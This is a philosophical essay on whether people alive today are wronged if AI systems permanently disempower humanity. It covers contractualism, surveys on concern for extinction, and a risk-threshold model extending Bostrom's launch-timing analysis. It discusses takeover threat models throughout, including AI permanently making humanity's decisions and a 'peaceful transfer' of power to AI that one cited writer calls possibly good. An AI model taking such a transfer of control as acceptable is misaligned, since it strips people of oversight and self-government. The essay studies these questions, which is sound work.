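In the 1970s Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what you get yourself, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. He thought a fair count of people's preferences should leave out the external ones. Suppose a town council has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the council counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from an admirer's preference as well as her own.

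Maria's wish that her daughter should have a say looks like an external preference. Two 34-year-old women, Maria's daughter and an orphan, might lose exactly the same thing in 2045. If we add Maria's concern to her daughter's loss, disempowering the daughter seems worse than disempowering the orphan, which is unfair to the orphan.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin that the council counts nobody twice in the pool case. The swimmer has one preference and the admirer has another, and each counts once. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but his reply doesn't explain why it should matter how many people are fond of the orphan.

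Contractualists have a better answer, because they don't add complaints together. The company has to justify itself to the daughter, the orphan and Maria separately, and having no parent who can also complain doesn't weaken the orphan's claim. Maria's complaint can include only her own losses, not her daughter's. Her losses are the success of her work and, if Feinberg is right about parents, some part of her own good that depends on her daughter's.

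A person's desire for her work to succeed is more than a preference about somebody else. Handfield thinks that even a minimally benevolent impartial observer would want the last generation's projects to flourish. If so, the failure of such a project is bad apart from whatever happens to the people it was meant for.

Dworkin worried especially about prejudice. A man who has spent forty years trying to keep his town white also has a project that later people could defeat, and it would be outrageous if this gave him a claim against them. A contractualist can reject his claim because his project denies other people equal standing, and the people he wants to keep out could not be expected to accept a principle that protected it. Maria, by contrast, wants her pupils to have a standing that they would otherwise lose.

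The charge of double counting is also hard to combine with the charge of borrowed value. A critic who thinks that people conceived after 2045 have no complaint of their own can't object that Maria's concern for them counts that complaint twice. Double counting is a danger only with people who would have existed anyway, such as her daughter and her pupils.

### A complaint that does not grow with the future

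Only people who are alive when someone takes away humanity's future, or who lived before then, can complain that their hopes for posterity have failed. The number of people alive today is the same whether the lost future would have held ten billion people or ten quadrillion. *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* makes a claim on behalf of the dead, but their number is fixed too.

This is a severe limit for longtermists, who think that improving the far future should be among our main priorities. Greaves estimates, fairly conservatively, that ten quadrillion people are still to come if we don't die out early. Raising the chance of imminent extinction by one in ten million would then mean the loss of a billion lives on average, so she considers it roughly as bad as an event that killed a tenth of the population. Posterity complaints couldn't add up to a figure like that, even if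 contractualists allowed them to be added. Maria's work would have failed just as completely if the lost future had been a thousand times larger.

Longtermists could keep the complaint and add impersonal reasons to create new people. *Saving lives vs creating lives* proposes that we have two kinds of reason to help a person who already exists, one directed at that person and one impersonal, but only a weak impersonal reason to bring a new person into existence. This explains why paying people to have babies is no substitute for bed nets that save children from malaria. But the weak reasons add up, and with enough possible people they can become overwhelmingly strong. On a view like this, Maria's complaint would be real but would make almost no difference to the total strength of our reasons.

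Others will welcome the limit on how much the posterity complaint can weigh. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) discusses Jeff McMahan's intuition that human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Roberts worries that, if this is right, extinction would be worse even than some futures in which humanity's survival makes things much worse for people who exist anyway. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, has a similar problem, since it can require us to create additional happy people even when this makes those already here much worse off. The posterity complaint can't lead to such demands, because its weight comes from the lives of people who exist and so can't outweigh everything else they have at stake.

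It also lets us avoid asking whether and how far humanity's continued existence is desirable. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen calls this question impossibly grand when asked in full generality. Maria can object to the failure of her work without estimating how good the next million years would have been.

A complaint that so few people could have might seem to lose its force quickly. Handfield considers a version of this worry about extinction. The stars will eventually go out, so some generation has to be the last, and its projects will fail whenever that happens. Which generation suffers this may seem not to matter from an impartial view. Handfield answers that delaying extinction benefits the people who would otherwise have been last, and isn't worse for the people who are last instead, because without the delay they would never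 have existed.

The same reasoning applies to self-government. If humanity keeps control in 2045 and loses it in 2345, teachers alive in 2345 may have the complaint that Maria would have had. But they can't say that the delay harmed them, because they wouldn't exist without it. The non-identity problem rules out complaints from people born under AI rule, but here it works in favor of Maria's generation. Each generation has a reason of this kind to put off the loss, and no later generation has a matching reason to want it sooner. How much anyone should give up for the delay is a separate question.

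### Objections that need no living complainant

Some philosophers think we can explain what is bad about losing the future without showing that it wrongs anyone alive today. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response to this value is to sustain humanity into the future. Similarly, someone who values a language for its own sake wants it to survive, and she doesn't have to show that its disappearance would harm anyone or that the world would be better with more speakers.

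Frick can also avoid the non-identity problem. He thinks that people's well-being matters on condition that they exist, but that it doesn't matter which people they are. Suppose Ana has a well-being of 5 in two outcomes. In the first, Ben also exists and has 3. In the second, Cleo exists instead of Ben and has 5. Frick can say that the second outcome is better although it is better for nobody. If self-governing people in 2120 would live better than the different people who would exist under AI rule, he can say that the self-governing future is better, although it too is better for nobody.

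But Frick's argument is about survival, and in Maria's world humanity survives. To object to a comfortable disempowerment, he would need to add that part of humanity's value lies in making its own decisions. This addition is plausible. If conservationists saved the tiger by moving every tiger to a well-run zoo, the species would survive, but many people who value tigers would think something important had been lost. Frick takes no position on how strong the reasons to sustain humanity are, or on exactly what they are reasons to do.

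In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo argues against all views that add a value of humanity itself to the value of future people's welfare, because he thinks the two values inevitably conflict. For example, if self-government has a value of its own, we might have reason to keep it even where everybody would be better off without it. Maria's complaint can also conflict with other people's welfare, but that conflict is between her and them, and we can ask who has more to lose.

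Beard and Kaczmarek think that people who might never exist can have claims, so they have to answer Finneron-Burns's point that nobody would be there to bear the burden. One reply is to treat never existing as equal to a life with a well-being of zero, so that anyone who misses out on a good life is worse off. But almost everything we do affects who is born. Some possible person would then have strong grounds for rejecting almost any principle, and we could hardly do anything without wronging somebody.

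Beard and Kaczmarek prefer Parfit's later view that existing can be *good for* a person without being *better for* her than not existing. If so, a possible person may have a claim to the benefit of existence, but it differs in kind from an existing person's claim to be better off, and we can give existing people's claims priority. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that a contractualist may also legitimately hold that possible people have no claims.

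If possible people can have complaints, a vast number of them may have a complaint about extinction. It is less clear whether they have one about comfortable disempowerment. The people born under AI rule receive the benefit of a good life. The people who would have been born in a self-governing world miss out on that benefit, but the two groups may be equally large and equally happy. Their claims then cancel out, unless having a share in governing makes a person's life better for her. So anyone who appeals to possible people to object to disempowerment still has to show that self-government is good for those who have it.

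Greaves thinks we should look first to future people's welfare, and that Scheffler exaggerates how much he disagrees with the broadly utilitarian account. Scheffler objects that this account treats concern for posterity as a moral duty and sympathy as our only motive. Greaves answers that the account is mainly about how much better the world's history will be if later generations exist and flourish, which gives us moral reasons whether or not we call them duties. A utilitarian can agree that people act from love as well as sympathy. In Greaves's picture, future generations matter, and they come to matter to us because we are somewhat decent and recognise this.

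Scheffler asked in his lectures why anyone should care about a ranking of possible populations, even if philosophers could agree on one. Maria has a more specific reason to hesitate, which is that the utilitarian account would count AI rule as an improvement if it led to more people and happier ones.

Owen Clifton objects to the utilitarian account of extinction for a related reason. He argues that losing a utopia would matter terribly and losing a dystopia would not, even though the dystopia might contain more total happiness. He reluctantly rejects an alternative on which we should postpone extinction so that rational activity continues. Critics of utilitarianism say that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people, and Clifton replies that we likewise have reason to make people rational but not to create rational people.

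Rational activity would be an odd thing for Maria to appeal to in any case, because people under AI rule could still do mathematics and argue about novels. If the AI systems reason too, there might be far more rational activity after 2045 than before, though hardly any of it would consist of human beings deciding what to do next.

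## Finding out how much people care about humanity's future

Maria is imaginary, and nobody knows how many real people are like her. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time, so hers is no stronger if a billion others share it. But the number matters for the claim that living people in general would be wronged, and not just a few teachers and campaigners. Psychologists have asked people about extinction and later generations, and there is some behavioural evidence too. Nearly all of this evidence is about whether people care, but to have a complaint, a person must also have something of her own at stake.

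### How bad people think extinction would be

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second takes away humanity's whole future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put this comparison to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Most put no catastrophe first and extinction last. Those participants then said which was worse, the step from no catastrophe to 80%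 of people dying or the step from there to everyone dying. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants read altered versions in which, for example, the catastrophe killed zebras, or made people sterile instead of killing them. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad. Its last column covers a separate sample of 71 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

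| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, but any surviving humanity has a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

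Parfit predicted the public's answer correctly. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims, so once 80% of humanity has died, the deaths of the remaining 20% don't seem to make the catastrophe much worse.

The sterilisation version is the closest to P. D. James's novel. In Britain it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The American increase was smaller, from 19% to 29%, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about six times in a hundred. This version also separates the loss of posterity from harm to the living less cleanly than it seems to. When 80% of people become sterile, billions who wanted children can't have them. A participant who thinks this is the worse step may be feeling sorry for those people, and may still think it terrible if nobody came afterwards.

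The promise of a wonderful future had the largest effect. Participants read that if humanity survived, there would be no more wars, crime or depression, and people would be much happier than they are today. They also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which wasn't in the basic version, so part of the effect may be due to that. For Maria's purposes, the important omission is who would be in charge. Humans in this future could be governing themselves or living comfortably without power, and we can't tell from these answers whether participants would have minded the difference.

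In a smaller survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% thought human extinction would be bad. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they agreed that it needs to be prevented, participants averaged 6.0. But they averaged only 4.5, close to the midpoint, when asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and their answers to this question only weakly predicted whether they thought extinction would be bad. So most of them probably weren't thinking of all the happy people who would never be born. They may have felt the kind of attachment to humanity that Scheffler describes, though Schubert and colleagues didn't ask about it.

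Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people whether human extinction would be bad and why. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% said it would be bad if humans went extinct within a hundred years, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were that all human progress would be lost, that we would have failed in our duty to protect future generations, and that people would die in pain. If humanity were disempowered but lived comfortably, nobody would die in pain, and AI systems might preserve and add to what people had achieved. The duty to future generations might still count against this outcome, but people who cite that duty are objecting on behalf of others.

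How strongly people care seems to depend on how the question is asked. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked another sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead only of transport and car crashes. People's answers about how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority are no more reliable a guide. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a threat to a city of a million people. Their median answer was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half, but considering the city first made no difference to how they ranked extinction against other issues.

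### How far ahead concern extends

Surveys about descendants come a little closer to Maria's case, because they assume that humanity survives. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026) surveyed two groups of about 500 American adults for *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*. They showed the first group a list of the present generation and the next fifty, counting 25 years to a generation, and asked how much moral concern each deserved. On average, people's concern extended 28 generations, or about 700 years, and they thought governments should consider the next 16 generations when making laws. The second group was asked to guess how other Americans would answer, and guessed too low on both questions, at 21 and 13 generations.

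People's answers varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation, which measures this spread, was 21 generations on a scale that stopped at 50. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) found in eight studies with 6,866 participants that about 20% cared equally about all future generations. Such people raise the average, so very few people may have given an answer close to 28 generations.

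The figure also measures how far into the future concern extends, not how strong it is. A participant who barely cares about people in the year 2700 counts the same as one who would give up half her income for them. Someone could also feel this concern for all fifty generations just by wishing them well, with no work of his own at stake.

Research on legacies comes closer to measuring people's personal stake in the future. In 2015 Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber asked some participants to write about how they wanted future generations to remember them. These participants then gave more to an environmental charity than a comparison group did. Because they gave real money, the result is stronger evidence than a stated opinion would be. But the effect followed a writing exercise, so it's unclear how much the wish for a legacy matters to people in everyday life.

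People can also want a legacy for different reasons. *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* (2026) distinguishes wanting to make a real contribution from wanting later people to think well of you. A person who wants only to be remembered may lose nothing when humanity loses control, because comfortable descendants could still honor her. A person who wants to contribute may lose something if her contribution, like Maria's, depends on later people governing themselves.

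The same study traces the wish for a legacy to our awareness of death, and describes it as a buffer against worry about how short life is. A hedonist could use this against Maria, arguing that if the purpose of caring about posterity is to make her less afraid of dying, it has served that purpose in version C, where she dies believing that people still run the world. But where a desire comes from doesn't determine what would fulfil it. People may want children partly because they fear being lonely in old age, and they still want the children to do well after they themselves are dead.

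### Players in a world about to be deleted

Nobody can run Scheffler's scenarios as an experiment, but game companies regularly shut down virtual worlds. In *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017) studied a test version of ArcheAge, an online fantasy game in which thousands of people build houses, farm, trade and fight. The test ran for eleven weeks, from December 2011 to February 2012, after which the company deleted every character and all the players' property. Kang and colleagues had records of about 275 million actions by 81,174 players. The paper's title contradicts a saying often attributed to Martin Luther, that he would plant his apple tree even if he knew the world would end tomorrow.

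Kang and colleagues compared what each player did on the last day with what that player usually did. Players largely stopped completing quests and raising their characters' levels, which people do mainly for the sake of later play. They sent more messages, formed more groups and exchanged more items. The tone of their public chat didn't become sadder. Only 334 players murdered another character of their own race in the last two weeks, although they no longer faced punishment for it. Kang and colleagues had also expected people to spend their savings at the end, but spending hardly changed.

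At first sight this supports a modest form of the afterlife conjecture, since players gave up the activities that needed a future and kept the others. The last players also spent their time enjoying one another's company, which is closer to what Wolf and Johnston would expect than to how James's characters behave.

The comparison group makes the result much less helpful to Scheffler. Kang and colleagues also looked at players who quit before the test ended, and they too stopped levelling up and doing quests on their last day. So people seem to abandon these activities when they themselves are leaving, whether or not everyone else is leaving too. Leaving while others stay is more like a person's own death than the end of humanity, and Scheffler claims that the second affects us in ways the first doesn't.

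The two groups did differ in other ways. Players who quit early were more likely to kill other characters on their last day, while those who stayed were more likely to form new groups. A shared ending may bring people together, but the players who stayed had chosen to, and they probably already liked the game and each other more.

A game is a poor substitute for a world in other ways too. The players went home and could play ArcheAge again when it was released. Nobody in the game was bringing up children or finishing a cathedral that someone else had begun, so there was no posterity to lose. The players presumably knew from the start that the company would delete everything, as is usual in such tests, and they spent weeks building houses anyway. That doesn't refute Scheffler's guess that a generation which had always known it was the last would lack confidence from the beginning, because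 people can enjoy building a sandcastle before the tide comes in when the rest of their lives doesn't depend on it.

To imitate disempowerment, a game company would have to keep the game world running and let players keep their houses and friends, but decide the outcome of every war and election itself. Some players would hardly notice, but the leader of a guild that had spent two months trying to win a castle probably would.

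### Arguing from birth rates and nuclear waste

In 2026, users of LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, argued about whether ordinary behaviour shows any strong concern for humanity's future. The argument began over the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which is about when launching very powerful AI would be best for people who are already alive. A critic objected that these people care a great deal about humanity's future, so an account of what is good for them shouldn't leave it out.

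Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, replied that this concern seems weak by almost every measure. People across the world are having fewer children. Research on personal finance shows that they value later benefits less than earlier ones. Emissions keep rising after decades of climate debate because people want cheap fossil fuels. He also cited Schubert and colleagues' finding that most people don't consider extinction uniquely bad.

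Bostrom also said that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who haven't been conceived yet. The critic answered that governments plan decades ahead when they make climate rules and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. He was also confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived out their lives happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and the climate than on amenities for the present population, and leave large debts to later generations.

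Birth rates are weaker evidence than Barnett suggests. A couple who have one child instead of three don't make humanity's survival any less likely, and they may be relying on other people's children to keep humanity going. Maria has only one daughter, but she has spent her working life on other people's children. The research on personal finance is mostly about how people treat their own future selves, and someone who can't save for retirement might still mind very much if her village disappeared after her death.

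Climate policy is better evidence, because people do have to choose between their own comfort and the welfare of those who come later. But one person's restraint makes almost no difference to the climate, so someone who cares may still see little point in acting alone. Law and Syropoulos add in The Conversation (2026) that people who wrongly believe few others share their concern may keep quiet about it, so politicians don't hear about it either. This could explain some of the gap between what people say and what their governments do, though the appeal of cheap petrol surely explains a lot of it too.

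The critic's examples also have limits. A government may bury nuclear waste deep underground because voters living nearby are frightened of it now. Even if it does so for the sake of people in five hundred years, it is protecting their health, not their power to decide anything. His example of universal infertility was a prediction of what politicians would say. In the sterilisation experiment, more than four in five participants in both countries ranked universal sterility as the worst of the three outcomes, which supports him up to a point. But fewer than half of those people thought that the final step made the biggest difference, as Barnett's view would suggest.

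What people say and do doesn't reliably show what is good for them. Bostrom notes that people may misunderstand their own interests, hold different beliefs about how risky AI is, or give the answers they think others will approve of. Behaviour can also mislead, because people often act against things they value deeply. For example, someone may intend for years to visit an ageing parent more often but not do it.

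Barnett grants that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but doubts that it outweighs their interest in whether they develop Alzheimer's or whether their parents die. He may well be right, but people can still have a complaint about losing that future even if other complaints outweigh it.

### Asking about control

All these researchers asked about people dying out, or about people living later, without saying who would be in charge. People who dread extinction may not also dread disempowerment. Barnett thinks a violent seizure of power by AI systems would be morally bad, but that a peaceful transfer through law and trade would probably be good or at least neutral. Other people may agree, or may agree only until they are told the arrangement is permanent.

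Schubert and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt. Participants could compare extinction with two long and equally happy futures, one in which people govern themselves and one in which AI systems permanently make the important decisions. If most thought the difference between the two happy futures was trivial compared with the difference between either and extinction, that would suggest that disempowerment troubles people mainly because they expect it to end badly. The researchers would have to make the happiness under AI rule believable, or participants' answers would also reflect fears about what the AI systems might do later.

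Even then, participants would be judging which future was better, and the well-wisher can do that as well as Maria can. To find out who has something to lose, researchers would have to ask people what they have spent years of their own lives on, whether they gave anything up for it, and whether they would have done the same if they had known that later generations would have no say. One retired teacher might say she would have taught anyway because she loved the children and the long summers, while another might say she would have taken the bank job she turned down.

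## Weighing the stake in a decision about risky AI

The AI systems that could deprive Maria of humanity's future might also give her a much longer life. To decide whether taking that risk is in her own interest, she has to compare what she would lose with the years she might gain. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* estimates how much risk existing people could accept from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and still expect longer lives.

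### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive now will die within decades. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly a life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stays there. That risk is about 0.07% a year, so people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everybody dies at once. Where *x* is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

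(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97%.

The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk was below 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%.

Bostrom's later models allow people to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk of failure is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is then 9.4 years from now, when the risk will be about 19%, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the wait to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries that success would bring count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Adding a moderate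 reluctance to gamble with one's life raises it to 8.4 years.

In more detailed models, safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

Bostrom says none of this supports a particular policy by itself. He left the interests of possible future generations for later work. When readers challenged him about this, he replied that he wouldn't defend a focus on existing people as the right view overall, but that it might be part of a better one.

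### Caring about parents, grandchildren and posterity

Even if we consider only people alive today, we have to decide whether to count their concern for one another. Under the heading "Other-focused prudential concerns", Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers an old woman who would gain from an early launch but would accept some delay for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait for a safer one. Young people also love their parents and grandparents, and may want an earlier launch for their sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns might roughly cancel out. If we give extra weight to people who are badly off, and count the old among them because they have little time left, then their concern for the young favours a slightly later launch, but he considers this effect minor.

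The grandmother and her grandson want different dates because they have different amounts of time left, so their interests cancel out. Maria's stake in posterity doesn't cancel out in this way, because nobody has a matching interest in humanity losing its future.

Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, where one reader objected that counting life-years leaves out other things people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said his passage on kin covers the wish about children, and that AI might help people understand the world better than they do now. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had put off and might never write.

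That last answer leaves out Maria's stake. The analysis he put off would take an impersonal view, counting everyone who might ever live. But Maria is alive now, so her stake belongs in the analysis he did write.

The critic who argued with Barnett over how much people care about humanity's future complained that the paper didn't make its main assumption clear enough. Bostrom answered that the assumption was in the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. The critic replied that considering existing people doesn't mean leaving out what they care about.

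### Counting welfare or counting preferences

The statistician Olle Häggström shares the critic's concern. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom mostly counts people's well-being rather than their preferences, and so leaves out Häggström's own concern for future generations. He imagines asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He doubts they would accept 95%, 20% or even 1%. He thinks it would be unacceptable paternalism to expose them to a 95% risk on the grounds that they are confused about what is good for them.

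Haggstrom also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Such consent would make a launch more legitimate, but it wouldn't settle Maria's complaint, because other people can't give up her claim for her.

Counting preferences would change the weight of posterity, but it would also mean counting the preferences of people who don't want to live for 1,400 years. And it would treat the well-wisher just like Maria if his desire for humanity to keep its future were as strong as hers.

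A related proposal, from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, is that governments' cost-benefit analyses should include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, including commitments to future generations. This has some precedent, since the US Department of Justice once counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for things that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, that would justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year on them.

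This is a sensible way to find out what citizens want from their government, but it's a poor measure of what Maria would lose. Shulman and Thornley follow the legal scholars Posner and Sunstein in treating a compromised moral commitment as a loss of welfare. They say this view follows most directly from the theory that satisfying any preference makes a person better off, but Parfit's case of the stranger on the train counts against that theory. On other theories, they argue that seeing a commitment compromised is usually unpleasant, but that doesn't apply to Maria in version C, where she never finds out. Rich people can also pay more than poor people to prevent the same loss.

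It is better to measure Maria's loss in years of her own life, counting only what makes her life go worse. What counts depends on the theory of well-being.

### Adding Maria's stake to the model

Bostrom's paper contains no term for such a loss. The extension below adds one, and neither the extension nor its numbers are his.

Suppose that a failed launch disempowers humanity permanently but leaves each person alive for another *L* years. Suppose also that losing humanity's future is as bad for her as losing *s* years of life. Failure is then worth *L* − *s* years to her, success is worth 1,400, and never launching is worth 40. Launching improves her prospects if

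(1 − *x*) × 1,400 + *x* × (*L* − *s*) > 40,

or, rearranged, if

*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 − *L* + *s*).

If disempowerment is comfortable and nobody dies early, *L* is 40. For each value of *s*, the table shows the highest risk that would still be in a person's interest. The last column assumes that success brings only 60 years of life, as in Bostrom's more modest case.

| What the loss is worth to her (*s*) | Limit if success brings 1,400 years | Limit if success brings 60 years |
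|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 100% |
| 10 years | 99% | 67% |
| 40 years | 97% | 33% |
| 1,360 years | 50% | 1.4% |

When *s* is zero, the model gives no reason to object to disempowerment. People who lose control live as long as they would have anyway, so they lose nothing by taking a chance on living longer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* comes close to this result. Bostrom says that, on his assumptions, even a 100% probability of misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) might be tolerable, because such a system wouldn't necessarily kill everyone.

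When *s* is 40, the loss cancels out the 40 years she has left. Failure is then as bad for her as immediate death is in Bostrom's simplest model, so the limit is again 97%. But if she has a stake in posterity, she also loses that when everybody dies, so setting *L* to zero and keeping *s* at 40 gives a limit of 94% for extinction.

An *s* of 1,360 is much harder to imagine. It means 1,400 years of healthy life under AI rule would be no better for her than 40 years in a world where people still governed themselves. She would then gain exactly as much from success as she would lose from failure, so she should accept the gamble only if success is more likely than failure.

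AI systems might also take control but still provide the cures. If they gave everyone 1,400 years, *L* would be 1,400 and the limit would be 1,360/*s*. Launching would then be in Maria's interest at any level of risk unless *s* was more than 1,360. The better the AI systems treat people, the weaker the case against launching based on Maria's own prospects becomes.

### If the future is at risk anyway

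All these figures depend on the assumption that humanity keeps its future if nobody launches. Bostrom argues that we face existential risks whether or not anyone launches, that these risks will probably grow as other technologies become more powerful, and that a superintelligence that worked as intended could reduce them.

Suppose there is a probability *b* that humanity would lose its future without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would remove this risk. Never launching is now worth 40 − *bs* years to Maria, so the limit becomes

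(1,360 + *bs*) / (1,400 − *L* + *s*).

If *b* is 0.2, *s* is 1,360 and *L* is 40, the limit is 60%, compared with 50% when the future is otherwise safe. So a person who cares deeply about posterity may have another reason to accept some risk from AI.

This assumes that a successful launch would protect self-government. In the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems could do whatever their owners asked and still leave most people with no influence. If a successful launch left the same one-in-five chance of losing the future, the limit would be about 56%. Anyone who cites Maria's concern for posterity as a reason to launch has to show that she would get a world that people run, as well as a longer life.

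### How large the stake could be

Economists have added similar terms to their models. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with people who care only about their own lives and face a 1% risk of extinction from AI over about a decade. With his baseline assumptions, they should spend 15.8% of national income each year on reducing that risk. He then adds a value for the welfare of future generations, assuming that there will be as many future people as there are now and that each of their lives is worth twice the remaining life of a typical 40-year-old American. This raises the best level of spending to 29.5%.

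Jones says that adding the term for future generations is easy but that choosing its size raises complicated philosophical issues. If the typical 40-year-old has 40 years left, Jones's choice makes future generations worth 80 years to each living person. With that value, the extended model gives a limit of 94% for comfortable disempowerment. But the term represents altruism, so it doesn't measure how much worse anyone's own life would go.

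The size of a person's stake depends on what they have put into the future. Maria can lose at most the value that her work for self-government added to her life. Suppose that a third of the value of her thirty years of teaching came from preparing children to be citizens, and that this whole third would be lost. Then *s* is 10 and her limit is 99%. If she could have another 1,400 years, her stake in posterity would hardly affect whether the gamble was good for her.

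Maria's stake matters more if we discount later years. At 3% a year, 40 years of life expectancy in Bostrom's model is worth about 18 years now, and 1,400 years is worth only about 33. Maria would gain about 14 discounted years from success, so a loss worth 10 discounted years would lower her limit to 59%. Her stake also matters more if the medical benefits turn out to be modest, as the last column of the table shows.

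Some people would put *s* far higher than 10. People have died for their country's independence, which suggests they valued it more than all the years they had left. But they may have done so for other people's sake, and such a sacrifice shows how much someone values a cause rather than how much worse her own life would go if it failed. Personal stakes still vary widely, and the imprisoned campaigner's is probably larger than Maria's.

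People also differ in what they would gain from an early launch of AI. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more reason to want one than people who are healthy and comfortable. A woman of 85 who has spent her life working for a cause may have a large stake in humanity's future and very little time to wait for safer AI.

A risk below a person's limit isn't automatically acceptable to her either, because launching later may be better for her than launching now or never. Suppose again that the risk of failure is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, but that failure means comfortable disempowerment. Without discounting, someone with no stake in posterity would do best to wait about nine years. Someone with an *s* of 1,360 would do best to wait about sixteen years, or about seventeen if a loss after her death still counts as hers. This second person could object to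 an immediate launch, even at a risk slightly below 50%, if the company could have offered her nearly as good a chance of a long life at much less risk to the future.

Averages can hide such people. Suppose that *s* is zero for ninety-nine people out of a hundred and 1,360 for the other one. The average is 13.6, which gives a limit of 99%, so a launch with a 75% risk of disempowerment looks very favorable. For the hundredth person, however, it would reduce the value of her prospects from 40 years to minus 640, even though people would benefit on average.
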